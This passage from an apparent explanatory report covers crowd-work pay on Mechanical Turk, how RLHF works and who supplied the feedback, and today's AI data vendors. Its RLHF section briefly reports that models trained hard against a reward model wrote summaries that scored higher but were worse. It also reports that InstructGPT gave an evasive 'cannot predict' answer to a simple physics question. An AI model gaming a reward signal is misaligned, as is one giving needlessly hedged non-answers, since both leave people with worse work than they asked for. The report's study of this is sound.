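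| Moss and colleagues, log | Completed CloudResearch tasks, 2015–19 | No | Mean $5.48 in late 2015, $6.85 in late 2019 |

### Why the results differ

The $10.41 figure is the easiest to explain. Moss and colleagues asked how much "people can earn", not how much the respondent earned, and acknowledged that this wording might raise the answers. A few very high answers also raised the mean. Among people who treated Mechanical Turk as a full-time job, the mean answer was $30.05 and the median $10.26.

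Workers' location also affects median earnings. Moss and colleagues surveyed only Americans, while Hara and colleagues did not limit their sample to one country. In the ILO survey, the median American worker earned more than three times as much as the median Indian worker, so a mixed group would have a lower median than an American one.

The type of task probably made a difference too. CloudResearch's customers mostly run studies, and in Hara and colleagues' log the median survey paid $4.88 an hour, compared with $1.24 for transcribing data. Judging pictures, products and videos paid a median of $8.94, although most of those tasks were video evaluations. The work that trained AI therefore included some of the best-paid and worst-paid tasks on the platform.

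The two logs' figures, which look furthest apart at about $2 and $5.48 an hour, average different things. Hara and colleagues took the median of workers' hourly rates, while Moss and colleagues took the mean of the hourly rates for individual tasks. The mean across tasks in Hara and colleagues' log, counting only those that paid something, is $6.53, which is higher than CloudResearch's figure for late 2015. Moss and colleagues called the $2 figure an outlier, but the records behind it are broadly consistent with their own.

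Moss and colleagues defended the mean with an example. Someone who does nine tasks for $1 each and one for $20 earns an average of $2.90 per task, while the median of $1 would not reflect the $20 payment. This reasoning holds for payments per task, but not for hourly rates, because tasks differ in length. Ten cents for 10 seconds is $36 an hour, and a dollar for 50 minutes is $1.20 an hour. The mean of the two rates is $18.60, but a worker who did both tasks earned $1.10 in just over 50 minutes, or about $1.32 an hour.

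It is better to divide all the money by all the time. Workers in Hara and colleagues' log earned an average of $95.96 each:

$95.96 × 2,666 workers ÷ 103,030 hours ≈ $2.48 an hour

This figure gives an hour of a busy worker's time the same weight as an hour of a beginner's, so the low result isn't just due to people who tried the site once and left. The researchers excluded unusually long and short tasks, which removed ten workers from the data, and the hours include gaps of up to a minute.

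By the end of the 2010s, an experienced American who chose tasks carefully could probably make $6 or more an hour, while many other workers made $2 or less. The median worker in Hara and colleagues' log earned less than the federal minimum wage, and so did the median American in the ILO survey once unpaid time was counted. Amazon's terms made workers independent contractors, so they had no right to the minimum wage, sick leave or compensation for injuries.

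Workers also differed in how much they needed the money. In Moss and colleagues' survey, 56 percent called Mechanical Turk paid leisure and only 20 percent mainly used the money for essentials. Berg cites another survey in which two thirds of respondents needed the money for basic expenses. Moss and colleagues' sampling was better suited to describing everyone with an active account. But about a third of the people they set out to recruit had done fewer than 100 tasks, so the average account holder is a poor guide to the people who did most of the work. Roughly 100,000 Americans did tasks each year, so even the 7.5 percent who called it a full-time job would come to about 7,500 people.

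### Why pay stayed low with thousands of requesters

Workers had alternatives to the worst requesters. Hara and colleagues recorded tasks from nearly 20,000 requesters, of whom 4,473 paid more than $7.25 an hour. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but workers earned much less because some of the low payers posted huge numbers of tasks. In a competitive market, workers would leave those requesters for better-paying ones until the low payers had to raise their rates.

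Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* that requesters on Mechanical Turk faced very little competitive pressure on pay. Monopsony is an employer's power to pay less than competition would force it to pay. The classic case is a town with one factory, but an employer has the same power wherever a pay cut drives few people away. Economists measure it with the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage change in the number of people willing to do a job when its pay changes by 1 percent. Under perfect competition, a requester who cut pay by a cent would lose every worker. On Mechanical Turk the elasticity was around 0.1, so a requester who cut pay by 10 percent would lose only about 1 percent of workers.

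In the 2018 working paper, Dube and colleagues analyzed how quickly nearly 645,000 batches of tasks disappeared from Mechanical Turk. About 40 percent of the records came from Ipeirotis, and they collected the rest themselves. Better-paid tasks might also be harder or duller, so comparing pay and speed directly would be misleading. Instead, they used software to predict each batch's pay and how long it would stay listed from its description, size and time limit, then checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also disappeared sooner than predicted. Those that paid 10 percent more disappeared only about 0.8 percent sooner.

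They also reanalyzed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. One offered 1,800 people the job of deciding whether an Amazon review was positive or negative. Each person saw a single price:

| Price | People offered the task | People who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 600 | 357 |
| 4 cents | 600 | 351 |
| 5 cents | 600 | 371 |

Raising the pay by two thirds attracted only 14 more people, which could easily be chance. This experiment alone is weak evidence, but the other four also gave low elasticities, as did the batches collected from the site.

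Dube and colleagues think the main reason is that tasks weren't interchangeable. They differed in how long they took, how interesting they were and whether the requester could be trusted to pay, and workers could not sort the list by real hourly pay. A worker who had found a tolerable task would often do it for 3 cents, even if an unfamiliar requester offered 5 cents for a similar one further down the page. Requesters set the price in advance and did not have to bargain. Thousands of them could therefore post tasks on the same site without competing much for any one worker. Workers also had less choice than the number of requesters suggests, since an earlier study that Dube and colleagues cite found that 10 percent of requesters posted over 98 percent of the tasks.

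In the simplest model, a requester who gains p from each completed task and faces an elasticity of η makes the most profit by paying

w = p × η / (1 + η)

With an elasticity of 0.1, a requester using all their power to hold down wages would pay one eleventh of the task's value. Dube and colleagues used a fuller model that also covers bonuses for people who keep working, and estimated that workers received less than 20 percent of what their work was worth. This estimate is much less certain than the elasticity, because it assumes that requesters used all the power they had, and because nobody measured what the tasks were worth to them.

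### Rejections and suspensions

Hara and colleagues knew the outcome of about 30 percent of the tasks in their log. Requesters had rejected only 0.6 percent of those, leaving the workers unpaid for them. Workers in Moss and colleagues' second survey reported a median rejection rate of 1 percent and a mean of 5.7 percent. But Bot Populi's *In Search of Flexibility* reports that about nine in ten workers in the ILO survey had work rejected or payment refused at least once.

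These figures are compatible, because the first two are based on tasks and the last on people. If each task has a 0.6 percent chance of rejection, the chance of at least one rejection in n tasks is 1 − 0.994ⁿ. That chance passes 90 percent after 383 tasks, which a regular worker could finish in days.

A rejection usually did more harm by lowering a worker's approval rate than by losing them a few cents in pay. More than a third of the tasks in Hara and colleagues' log required a minimum approval rate. A worker with 10 rejections in 200 tasks had a rate of exactly 95 percent, and so could not take tasks that required more than 95 percent. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may have abandoned tasks they thought might be rejected, to protect their rates. If so, the rejection rate was low partly because workers never submitted some of the work they did.

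Amazon could suspend an account, which cut the worker off from every requester. Krystal Kauffman worked full-time on Mechanical Turk after an illness in 2015 and later became an organizer. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes suspensions by faulty algorithms, requesters who rejected completed work in bulk, and security rules that could get family members banned for sharing an internet address. Krista Pawloski, another longtime worker and organizer, wrote in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an article for the magazine In These Times, that Amazon removed people without explanation every few months.

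Moss and colleagues found a much happier workforce. Their respondents said that 85 percent of requesters treated them fairly, compared with 74 percent of employers elsewhere, and 90 percent of respondents were satisfied with the amount of stress. Neither this survey nor organizers' accounts can establish how common suspensions were. Organizers hear from people with problems, while Moss and colleagues asked about requesters, not Amazon, and invited only people who had recently completed a task, which excluded anyone suspended before then.

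### Turkopticon and Dynamo

According to Pawloski, the student researchers Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon as a class project in 2008. Workers used it to rate requesters, so other workers could avoid those who paid badly or rejected good work. It collected more than half a million reviews.

Turkopticon addressed one cause of monopsony, which was how little workers knew about requesters. But it could not make requesters pay for rejected work, and it helped only the workers who used it. Over time it became an organization run by workers. Pawloski says that in recent years it helped more than 1,000 people reverse mistaken suspensions. Kauffman says its organizers met Amazon's staff to pass on complaints and suggest fixes, though Amazon was free to ignore them.

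Dynamo, from Stanford University, was a website where workers could plan joint campaigns. They used it to write guidelines for academic requesters on fair pay, and in 2014 to organize letters to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. The guidelines were voluntary, and Kauffman recalls that only a handful of institutions adopted fair-pay rules. One American in the ILO survey wanted "standardized guidelines to fair pay like Dynamo". Average pay in CloudResearch's records rose by 25 percent between 2015 and 2019, and Moss and colleagues thought changing norms among academics might be one reason. Competition between requesters was another possibility, and their data can't separate the two.

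Workers could not always tell who their customers were, because requesters could use pseudonyms. Pawloski once spent a day saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times for a requester that never gave its name, and she concluded that it was Google. One of her favorite jobs helped train AI to find brick kilns in satellite pictures to help track child labor violations.

### The closure in 2026

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, and said that "existing users will not be impacted by this change." On August 25, news broke that the whole platform would close on September 30. By Kauffman's account, only some workers saw the banner on the website, and most of the workers she encountered heard the news from each other. Amazon emailed workers two days later, thanking them for their contributions and telling them to update their payment details.

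Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk. It wrote that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close this one "following an assessment."

Pawloski was not surprised. She told CNBC that the platform had been in decline for years, as Amazon put less into improving it and many workers moved to rivals, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. The article also suggested that AI had closed the gap between what people and machines could do, citing a 2023 study in which up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models for their tasks. That could have made the platform's answers less valuable, but the article also reports that the market for labeled data was growing. Competition therefore seems the more likely explanation, although Amazon has confirmed neither.

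Kauffman saw the closure as part of the same arrangement that had kept pay low, in which workers bore the platform's risks and had little power over its rules. She rejected the argument that people had simply chosen low-paid work, since she herself had "no meaningful choice". Pawloski, too, had started working full time on Mechanical Turk in 2012, after losing her job, so that she could care for her son. Refusing tasks would have hurt both women far more than it hurt someone who did a few surveys in the evening.

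Workers had about five weeks to find other income. Requesters had until October 30 to approve finished work and pay bonuses, and transaction records were to stay available until January 28, 2027, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026). Turkopticon had already begun helping workers on competing platforms.

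## How did human preferences become a way to train language models?

Most labeling tasks on Mechanical Turk had workers answer factual questions, such as whether a photograph showed a Burmese cat, and an expert could in principle settle the answer. But there is no single correct summary of a long letter, or correct reply to someone who is nervous about a date, though some are better than others. Developers therefore began asking people which of two outputs they preferred, and used their choices to train *language models*, programs that generate text one piece at a time, to write better responses.

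In a *preference comparison*, a person chooses which of two options they prefer. Players of von Ahn's game Matchin were already making such comparisons in 2008, when they picked the more appealing of two pictures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a model that predicts what people will prefer, then trains the language model to produce outputs that the preference model scores highly.

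### Why ask for a comparison?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its behavior to earn more, so somebody has to decide what to reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which has no score. Writing a formula for a good backflip is hard, and so is demonstrating one with such an unfamiliar body. But anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. The researchers made about 900 of these comparisons themselves in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

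People could have scored each clip out of ten instead of comparing clips, but one person's 7 may be another's 5. Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their scores. The researchers also tested both kinds of feedback using a computer in place of the person. Comparisons worked much better for simulated robots, but neither kind was consistently better for Atari video games.

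A comparison also doesn't show why someone preferred answer A to answer B, or whether A is any good. If both answers contain a made-up fact, the choice still rewards one of them.

### How RLHF works, step by step

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize posts from Reddit, a discussion site. In one post, a 20-year-old asked for advice about his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. With invented summaries and scores, RLHF would use this post as follows:

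1. The language model writes two summaries. Summary A mentions the first date and the bicycles, while summary B mentions only the beach.
2. A person reads the post and both summaries and picks one, say A.
3. The developers use thousands of such choices to fit a *reward model*, which reads a post and a summary and gives the summary a single number, r. Suppose it gives A 1.2 and B 0.2.
4. The language model writes summaries of many posts and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then changes the language model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely.

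The third step needs a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

For scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1:

1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 1 / 1.368 ≈ 0.73

The reward model therefore predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10.2 and 9.2 would give the same prediction. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

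To fit the reward model, the developers calculate a penalty of −log P for each comparison, where P is the probability the model gave to the summary the person chose, and adjust the model to minimize the average penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising choice has more influence. Choosing B isn't necessarily a mistake, since the formula gives B a 27 percent chance of being chosen. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes separately by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers A's probability from 73 to 71 percent.

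The fourth step involves no people, which makes RLHF affordable. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons, and their reward models then scored a million summaries in each main training run. But a reward model only imitates people's judgments, and a language model can learn to write things that score well without being good. As the researchers trained models harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

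Developers limit this problem by subtracting a penalty when the language model moves too far from where it started:

R = r − β × log(π_new / π_old)

π_old is the probability the language model gave the output before this training, and π_new is the probability it gives afterward. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. If training has made a summary 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.05 × log 100 ≈ 0.23, which lowers a score of 1.2 to 0.97.

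### The first contributors judged video clips

Apart from the backflip and a few similar tests, Christiano and colleagues got most of their human feedback from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For each task, the contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of one- to two-second clips, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers estimated that five hours of this work, enough for one Atari game, would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computer time.

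Contractors had instructions to "select the one in which better things happen." For one robot, "better" meant that its center moved farther to the right. For Atari games, contractors had to play for five minutes before judging, and they could always answer "tie" or "can't tell".

Each of these tasks had a real score, which the researchers hid from the program and used to test how well it had learned. People's choices were usually slightly less useful for training than choices a computer made from the hidden score. Among the robots, only one called Ant learned better from people. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, and this worked better than the hidden score's simple bonus for staying upright.

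The paper thanks four contractors by name, but does not report how the researchers chose them or how often they agreed.

### From shortcuts to closer supervision

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labelers from the data company Scale AI received instructions and about 100 examples, and picked the best of four outputs. On summaries, the researchers agreed with the labelers only 46 percent of the time and with each other about 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would have given 25 percent.

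The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the original text, and the labelers preferred their summaries to ones written by people. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labelers checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences, which would have rewarded the model for copying.

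Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same OpenAI researchers, responded by working much more closely with the labelers. They hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. During paid training, new labelers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough were kept on. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements over video.

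The judgments also took more effort. Before reading the post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because ambiguities are harder to notice once you know the story. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time on a test set, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the labelers may not have understood the researchers any better than the researchers understood each other. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 46 percent, because two people choosing at random between two summaries would agree 50 percent of the time.

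The comparisons worked well as training data. People preferred summaries from the model trained on them to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitating Reddit users' summaries. Part of the improvement came from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the result for a larger model trained on comparisons by about 5 percentage points, to around 65 percent.

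### Forty people and InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. They trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, with help from about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI.

Applicants took a screening test. The researchers checked how often applicants agreed with them about which outputs were better and which text was sensitive, and graded the applicants' answers to delicate requests. The rough cutoffs were 75 percent agreement and 6 out of 7 for the answers. The researchers also asked which topics or cultural groups applicants felt able to judge, hoping to build a team that covered many of them.

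The contractors first wrote answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking saves reading time because ranking four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

The labelers' guidelines defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" at length, with examples. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

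Labelers preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters as the full-size GPT-3. A second group of contractors, whose choices had not been used to train the model, had similar preferences. Using a small team's judgments to change the full-size model took relatively little computing. The main RLHF run used less than 2 percent of the computing that had gone into training GPT-3.

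Labelers' preferences also changed the model in unintended ways. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward answers that expressed uncertainty.

In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned from the labelers, the researchers who wrote the guidelines, and the OpenAI customers who supplied most of the ranked requests, rather than from human values in general. In a survey with 19 responses, 22 percent of labelers were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. To save money, the researchers had only one labeler judge each of most comparisons, so the data often couldn't show where labelers disagreed.

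### Anthropic's workers

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) returned to Mechanical Turk and invited experienced workers in the United States to talk to Anthropic's language model about anything they liked. At each of the model's turns, workers saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there.

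In a separate task, workers tried to make the model behave badly and chose the more harmful reply, so that Bai and colleagues could train it to avoid such replies. The researchers warned the workers that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the other task.

About 20 people produced roughly 80 percent of the early data. The researchers read some of their conversations and kept the people who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. These people and others hired through Upwork formed a group of about 30 who received the most important tasks and talked with the researchers daily in a chat channel.

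Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them to be suspicious of web links and statistics and never to reward a false statement. If both replies had serious problems, workers were to choose a button near the middle of the scale. The researchers left out comparisons marked with the weakest level of preference.

| Paper | Who made the comparisons | How researchers chose them | Agreement |
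|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors, and sometimes the researchers | Not reported | Not reported |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Speed and agreement with researchers | 77% with researchers, 72% with each other |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Screening test, including agreement with researchers | 73% with each other |
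| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers, about 30 of them in a select group | Quality of their writing | About 63% with researchers |

### How much does disagreement matter?

Agreement of 63 percent sounds poor when tossing a coin would give 50. But people with exactly the same tastes would also disagree often if the choice was close. Suppose two people each have a 73 percent chance of preferring A, as in the Bradley-Terry example, and decide independently. They both choose A or both choose B with probability

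0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61

A low agreement rate can mean careless workers, different tastes or two outputs of similar quality. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least skilled labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85 percent for the most skilled on the easiest. Researchers agreed with each other about 95 percent of the time after discussing the pairs, so agreement can also come from people persuading each other.

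Bai and colleagues decided against judging workers by their agreement scores, partly because workers who often raised hard topics tended to score lower. The better reply in those conversations was less obvious. The reward model also seemed to smooth out some of the disagreement. On about 320 test comparisons, it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it had learned from the workers.

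Some evidence suggests that selecting labelers by agreement helps less than one might expect. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did not improve when they left out labelers with low agreement. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the screened group. Neither result is decisive, because Stiennon and colleagues had already removed the weakest labelers, and Ouyang and colleagues' two groups may have judged different outputs.

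### What came from crowd platforms, and what was new

RLHF kept the basic form of a Mechanical Turk task, in which a person makes a small judgment with little context. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study saw a second or two of a game. InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers without knowing where anyone would use them.

Researchers still used check questions, but they now checked the answers against their own opinions. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, which let them compare labelers with each other, and they sometimes answered questions themselves. They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments." Unlike a misspelled reCAPTCHA control word, a labeler's disagreement with OpenAI's researchers about a summary might reflect different taste rather than a mistake.

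Asking several people to judge the same item became less common. Unlike ImageNet's researchers, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one choice per pair so that they could cover more pairs. A majority vote of three people would have raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but at three times the cost.

A typical Mechanical Turk requester knew workers only by number, but the teams collecting preferences trained people, answered their questions and worked with them for months. The groups were also much smaller, so each person's tastes had more influence. About 49,000 workers had sorted ImageNet's pictures, while a few dozen people taught InstructGPT which answers were better.

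Pay was probably better than is typical on Mechanical Turk. Bai and colleagues tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage, and raised the pay per task when workers reported that a slower model was taking more of their time. Of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered the survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair and two were neutral. The survey was anonymous, but OpenAI ran it and fewer than half the team replied.

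These contributors knew that they were working on AI, and Stiennon and colleagues thank 36 of them by name. Users of the finished products had much less reason to know about them. Anthropic told workers on the harmful-content task that the project was confidential. The researcher Sasha Luccioni called targeted human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the quality of chatbots at the time, in press excerpts collected by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She and others argued that companies deliberately played down the workers' role because it would spoil the impression of an intelligent machine. Companies disclosed the work to other researchers in their papers, but few customers read the appendix of a technical paper.

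### How far have machines replaced the comparisons?

Good comparisons can be expensive and slow to collect, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A language model can make them instead. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept people's comparisons for helpfulness but used a model's for harmlessness. A few people wrote a list of principles, and the model chose the reply that fit them better, which replaced thousands of individual human choices about harm.

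This works only if the model chooses roughly as people would. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries. The smallest matched people's preferences 62.7 percent of the time, the middle one 73.8 percent and the largest 78.0 percent. The largest model agreed with people about as often as Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with the researchers, although the two sets of pairs may have differed in difficulty. Current models are much stronger and may do better, but the test still required people's choices to compare the models' choices against.

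Other tasks don't need comparisons. A program can check a model's answer to a math problem against a known answer, or run tests on software the model writes. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the reward comes from such a check and might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward model trained on people's preferences. This method needs the kind of answer key that comparisons were meant to avoid, and a person or another program still has to supply the problems and the means of checking the answers.

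Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes RLHF as one of several methods that developers now combine. They first train a model on examples of instructions and good answers. They then use RLHF and related methods to shape its style and other qualities that are hard to define. For example, no program can check whether a blunt or a sympathetic reply is better for someone panicking about a presentation. For tasks with checkable answers, developers use verifiable rewards to improve the model's performance.

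Preferences therefore still matter most where they did in 2017, on tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify. But people no longer have to make every comparison. Lambert's book also covers feedback from AI models, which can grade answers using *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a particular request. Much of the leading research happens inside companies that do not publish it, so it is hard to say what share of comparisons people still make. They do still make some, and Lambert describes a large industry that sells RLHF and related services to AI developers.

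## Who supplies paid feedback to AI companies today, and on what terms?

Many of the people who compare, write and grade answers for AI developers work through a *data vendor*, a company that recruits data workers and sells their labels, writing or ratings. Scale AI was already a data vendor when its labelers ranked answers for InstructGPT. The largest vendors, which investors now value at tens of billions of dollars, recruit lawyers, doctors and programmers as well as people with no special training.

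### From developer to worker

The developer decides what data it wants and pays the vendor for it. Some vendors employ the workers themselves. Others hire freelancers through their own websites or outside recruiters, so a worker may be two or three companies away from the developer.

Katya, a former journalist, had lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT when she saw a LinkedIn post in which a company called Crossing Hurdles offered copywriting work from $45 an hour. The link took her to another company, Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. After she started there, her managers told her only that the data was for "the client". The journalist Josh Dzieza tells her story in an investigation for The Verge, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). He uses a pseudonym for Katya because she, like most of the workers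 he interviewed, feared retaliation.

The vendor usually knows the most, because it deals with both the customer and the worker and knows what one pays and the other earns. Workers see the task and their own pay. The developer may know little about how the vendor treats workers, as OpenAI's replies about its labelers in Kenya suggest. People running a project can be equally uninformed. In *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay by a television writer who took up this work, the person announcing a cancellation writes, "I had no idea this was coming."

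### Sama's work for OpenAI

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with employees in Kenya, Uganda and India. About three dozen workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. TIME's investigation of the project, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), is based on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers.

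This work was ordinary labeling, not the preference comparisons used in RLHF. OpenAI used the labels to train a tool that detects harmful text, which it later built into ChatGPT. It also used the work to help remove such text from training data.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Sama disputed much of what its workers said about conditions:

| | Workers and documents, according to TIME | Sama's reply |
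|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some workers only in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

Workers took home between 11 and 16 percent of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid, by TIME's figures, or between 12 and 30 percent by Sama's. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, and it declined to say which jobs paid close to its top figure of $3.74 an hour. The two accounts are close on pay for the junior labelers who made up most of the teams. TIME puts it at $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, and Sama's lowest figure is $1.46.

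The two accounts of the workload differ much more. Labeling 250 passages in nine hours leaves just over two minutes for each, while labeling 70 leaves almost eight. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so the higher target would have left little time to think about a long one or recover from reading it. All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental harm, and one said he had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. Four interviews can't establish how common such harm was among three dozen people, but the payslips and contracts are strong evidence about the money.

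OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual counseling, limited exposure to explicit material and let workers opt out without penalty. If that understanding was wrong, OpenAI did not find out during the months it was buying this work.

The project ended eight months early, when Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI after problems with a separate job. In February 2022, Sama had collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI, which paid $787.50 for them. Some were classified in a billing document under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

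Four employees said their managers gave them another reason for ending the OpenAI work: TIME's report that same month on Sama's content moderators for Facebook. Three days after that report appeared, Sama's chief executive told colleagues that the OpenAI work would wind down, so bad publicity probably contributed to the decision.

When Sama told the labelers that it no longer wanted to expose them to such material, one recalled answering that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Most of them moved to other work and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, and the rest lost their jobs.

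### The main vendors in 2025 and 2026

Scale AI and Surge AI grew by supplying the general feedback used to train chatbots. According to Dzieza, thousands of their workers wrote things a helpful assistant might say and scored the chatbots' answers. Scale recruits freelancers through a platform called Outlier. Nieman Lab reported that in December 2024 an Outlier recruiter contacted Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate, through her university's job portal and offered her a "writing expert" role, although she had never done data work. Surge AI recruits through DataAnnotation, and applicants can't tell from the name that the two are connected.

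Surge reached a valuation of $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The same column lists Turing, another vendor, at $2.2 billion. Turing calls itself a "research accelerator for frontier AI labs" in *Medical Experts*, a listing for American doctors on AITraining.jobs. The listing doesn't state the pay.

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match technology companies with engineers overseas, using interviews conducted by AI. The founders changed the business because so many AI developers asked for professionals who could produce training data. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had valued the company at $20 billion, twice its 2025 valuation.

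Foody, Mercor's chief executive, also wrote that the company had "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI models. That figure probably counts everyone who has signed up. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report republished by Malaysia's The Star, says that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. Those contractors made up about one in 170 of the network and earned an average of roughly $930 a week. That average is consistent with many people working part-time at good rates, but it doesn't show how evenly Mercor spreads the work.

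Google relies on contractors such as GlobalLogic for many of the people who rate its search results and AI answers. Kirn Gill II, who rates search quality, described these workers as "little more than employee ID numbers" in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study from the Communications Workers of America. Its affiliate, the Alphabet Workers Union, carried out the study with the advocacy group TechEquity, apparently in 2025, surveying 160 data workers in the United States and interviewing 15. A union campaigning for better conditions may hear more from people with complaints, so the survey's percentages may not hold for all American data workers.

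### Why developers wanted lawyers and doctors

Ratings from general workers had taught chatbots to sound clever, but the chatbots' answers were often too unreliable for professional use. Coding was an exception, Dzieza explains, because a program can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI developers therefore began paying professionals to write rubrics for work in their fields, so that software could grade a model's attempts.

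This changes how much a developer can afford to pay for an hour of work. Suppose a lawyer who earns $100 an hour spends four hours writing a question about a withheld rent deposit, an ideal answer and a list of criteria, such as whether a response gives the correct legal deadline. That costs $400, or 40 cents an answer if software uses the list to grade 1,000 answers. If the lawyer instead spent five minutes grading each answer, each would cost more than $8.

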